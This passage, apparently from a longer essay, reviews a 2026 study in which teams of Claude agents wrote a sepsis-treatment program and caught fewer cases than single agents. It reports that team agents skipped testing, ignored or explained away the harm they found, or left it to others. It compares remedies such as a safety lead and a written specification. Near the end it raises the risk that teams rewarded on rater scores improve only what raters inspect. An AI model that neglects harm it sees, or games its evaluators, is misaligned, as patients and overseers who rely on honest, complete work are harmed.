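*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this happens and how to stop it. In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

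No program could meet both goals. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. The first goal required treating at least 27 people, but the budget allowed for only 14, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. Anyone who thinks a single Claude agent makes this choice well will want a team of Claude agents to make the same one.

In each team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and assigned them to eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model. They worked for one user and had no reason to compete, unlike the agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested, which had separate clients. The teams' programs still caught fewer sepsis cases than programs written by single agents.

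The researchers call the main cause diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists use this term to explain why bystanders who would help someone in trouble if they were alone do nothing in a crowd. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it would let patients die. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it. Some ignored the problem, some explained it away, and some left it to another agent because it was outside their part of the work.

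The copy who counted crashes didn't know what his ranking was for, but some of these agents saw the harm and stayed within their assignment anyway. Srinivasan and colleagues note that this can be sensible in a single agent, since developers train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that takes too much initiative can be dangerous. Hugh's copies may do the same if his manual tells them to answer the question as written.

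The researchers tried a long list of remedies. The next table gives averages over five models. The first column of figures shows how many more sepsis cases in a hundred each arrangement caught than an ordinary team did. The last shows how much of that advantage is left after a statistical adjustment for whether the agents tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Additional cases caught, out of 100 | Left after the adjustment |
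|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Having a safety lead restored most of the testing and fixing that single agents did. The specification was a document about safety that the manager wrote before dividing the work. It didn't lead to more testing, but the programmers seem to have made more cautious choices within their own parts. Only the two together worked reliably on this task for every model.

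Group chat helped the two most capable models, but not reliably. Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to think about the safety of the whole system. A reviewer could approve one part or send it back, but a program can be dangerous even when each part meets the instructions its author was given. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't work either, and neither did having them report concerns to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them.

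The pattern suggests that somebody needs to know the purpose of the whole, be responsible for protecting it, and be able to change the parts. When every agent has this job, each can apparently assume that another will do it. This is a little surprising because we might expect copies of one model to realize that if they all think this way, nobody will act.

The experiment gives good evidence that a safety lead helps, because the researchers changed the arrangement and kept the task the same. Their explanation of why it helps is less secure, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 already knew how each program had turned out when it read the transcripts and recorded who had tested and fixed what. It had to support every judgment with a quotation but may still have searched harder for signs of neglect when the outcome was bad.

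In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly false. Giving the team both a lead and a specification was again the most reliable remedy, though the Claude Opus 4.6 team still scored 8 points below the single agent. Testing and fixing consistently explained the gap for only one model. On Shen and colleagues' consulting jobs, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough for teams of Opus 4.1 to do better than a single agent. All these tests used Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

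A parent in HCH could also appoint a safety lead. For example, the root might ask an extra child, "Will this plan save as many lives as $20 million could, and if not, what should we change?" In weak HCH, that child would see the plan in his question but not the work behind it. He could start by asking about deaths, and might well discover the suburban roads. With pointers, he could also inspect the other branches. But the safety lead in the experiment had to understand a program written by eight colleagues, which is a much smaller job than understanding the work of a billion copies in a day.

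### What improves with better models

Some of these failures shrink as models get better. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the weakest models were about half as successful when they had to share a problem. The loss shrank steadily as capability increased, though even the strongest models lost something. ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's August experiments, reports that newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 coordinated better but that fundamental problems remained.

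Diffusion of responsibility has followed no such trend. On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, fell 59 percentage points short of a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6, which are less capable. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

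These gaps need careful interpretation, because a team can match a single agent just by being equally careless. But they mean that a developer can't predict a team's behavior by testing one of its members or testing the team on a different task.

*ToMAS* (2026) argues that agent teams are limited by coordination rather than by the models' ability. Clear roles and written procedures reduce design failures, but agents still misjudge what their colleagues know and intend. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that coordination and ability aren't fully separate, since more capable models also asked for and combined facts well enough to lose less. The argument fits the sepsis task better, because the agents there could fix the program and did so more often when one of them had that job.

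A careful, intelligent person in HCH should be at least as good as today's models at asking for a missing fact and putting two facts together. But however capable a copy is, he can't work out from ability alone whether a problem outside his question is his to solve, so the designers have to settle that when they write his instructions. A rule that every copy must fix everything he notices would bring back all the trouble caused by copies who start on the whole problem themselves.

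Current teams may also perform worse than they could because their models haven't been trained to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams consist of ordinary models with elaborate instructions, and predicts that developers will start training agents as teams. By then the large AI companies were already hiring for this work, and OpenAI's multi-agent researchers had contributed to its gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

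This kind of training would give agents the practice that Shah's coalition of Shahs was supposed to need. But if developers reward a whole team for results that people rate highly, the team could go from neglecting the finished product to improving only the parts that the raters look at.
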